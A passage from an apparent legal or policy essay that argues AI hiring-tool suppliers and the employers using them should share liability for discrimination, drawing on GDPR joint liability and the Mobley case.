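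Making only the employer liable assumes that it can push its supplier to improve. A large bank may be able to insist on an audit, but a company that hires ten people a year has to accept the supplier's standard contract, which may make the customer responsible for any discrimination.

It therefore seems best to make both liable, each for what it controls. But an applicant may then have to work out which of them was at fault before she can recover anything. The GDPR already addresses this problem for unlawful uses of personal data. If two organisations share responsibility for the harm, the person can claim full compensation from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. An organisation escapes liability only if it proves that it wasn't responsible in any way.

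Making both companies liable would be harsh on a supplier whose customer had gone bankrupt, since the supplier could have to pay for both. But it would be fairer than leaving the loss with the applicant, who had no say in the model or the threshold. The applicant would still first have to prove that the system harmed her unlawfully. In *Mobley*, the supplier had no right to demand the applicant data from its customers, and some of those customers sent the plaintiffs back to the supplier. A law that makes both companies liable should therefore also specify which of them must keep that data and produce it in court.
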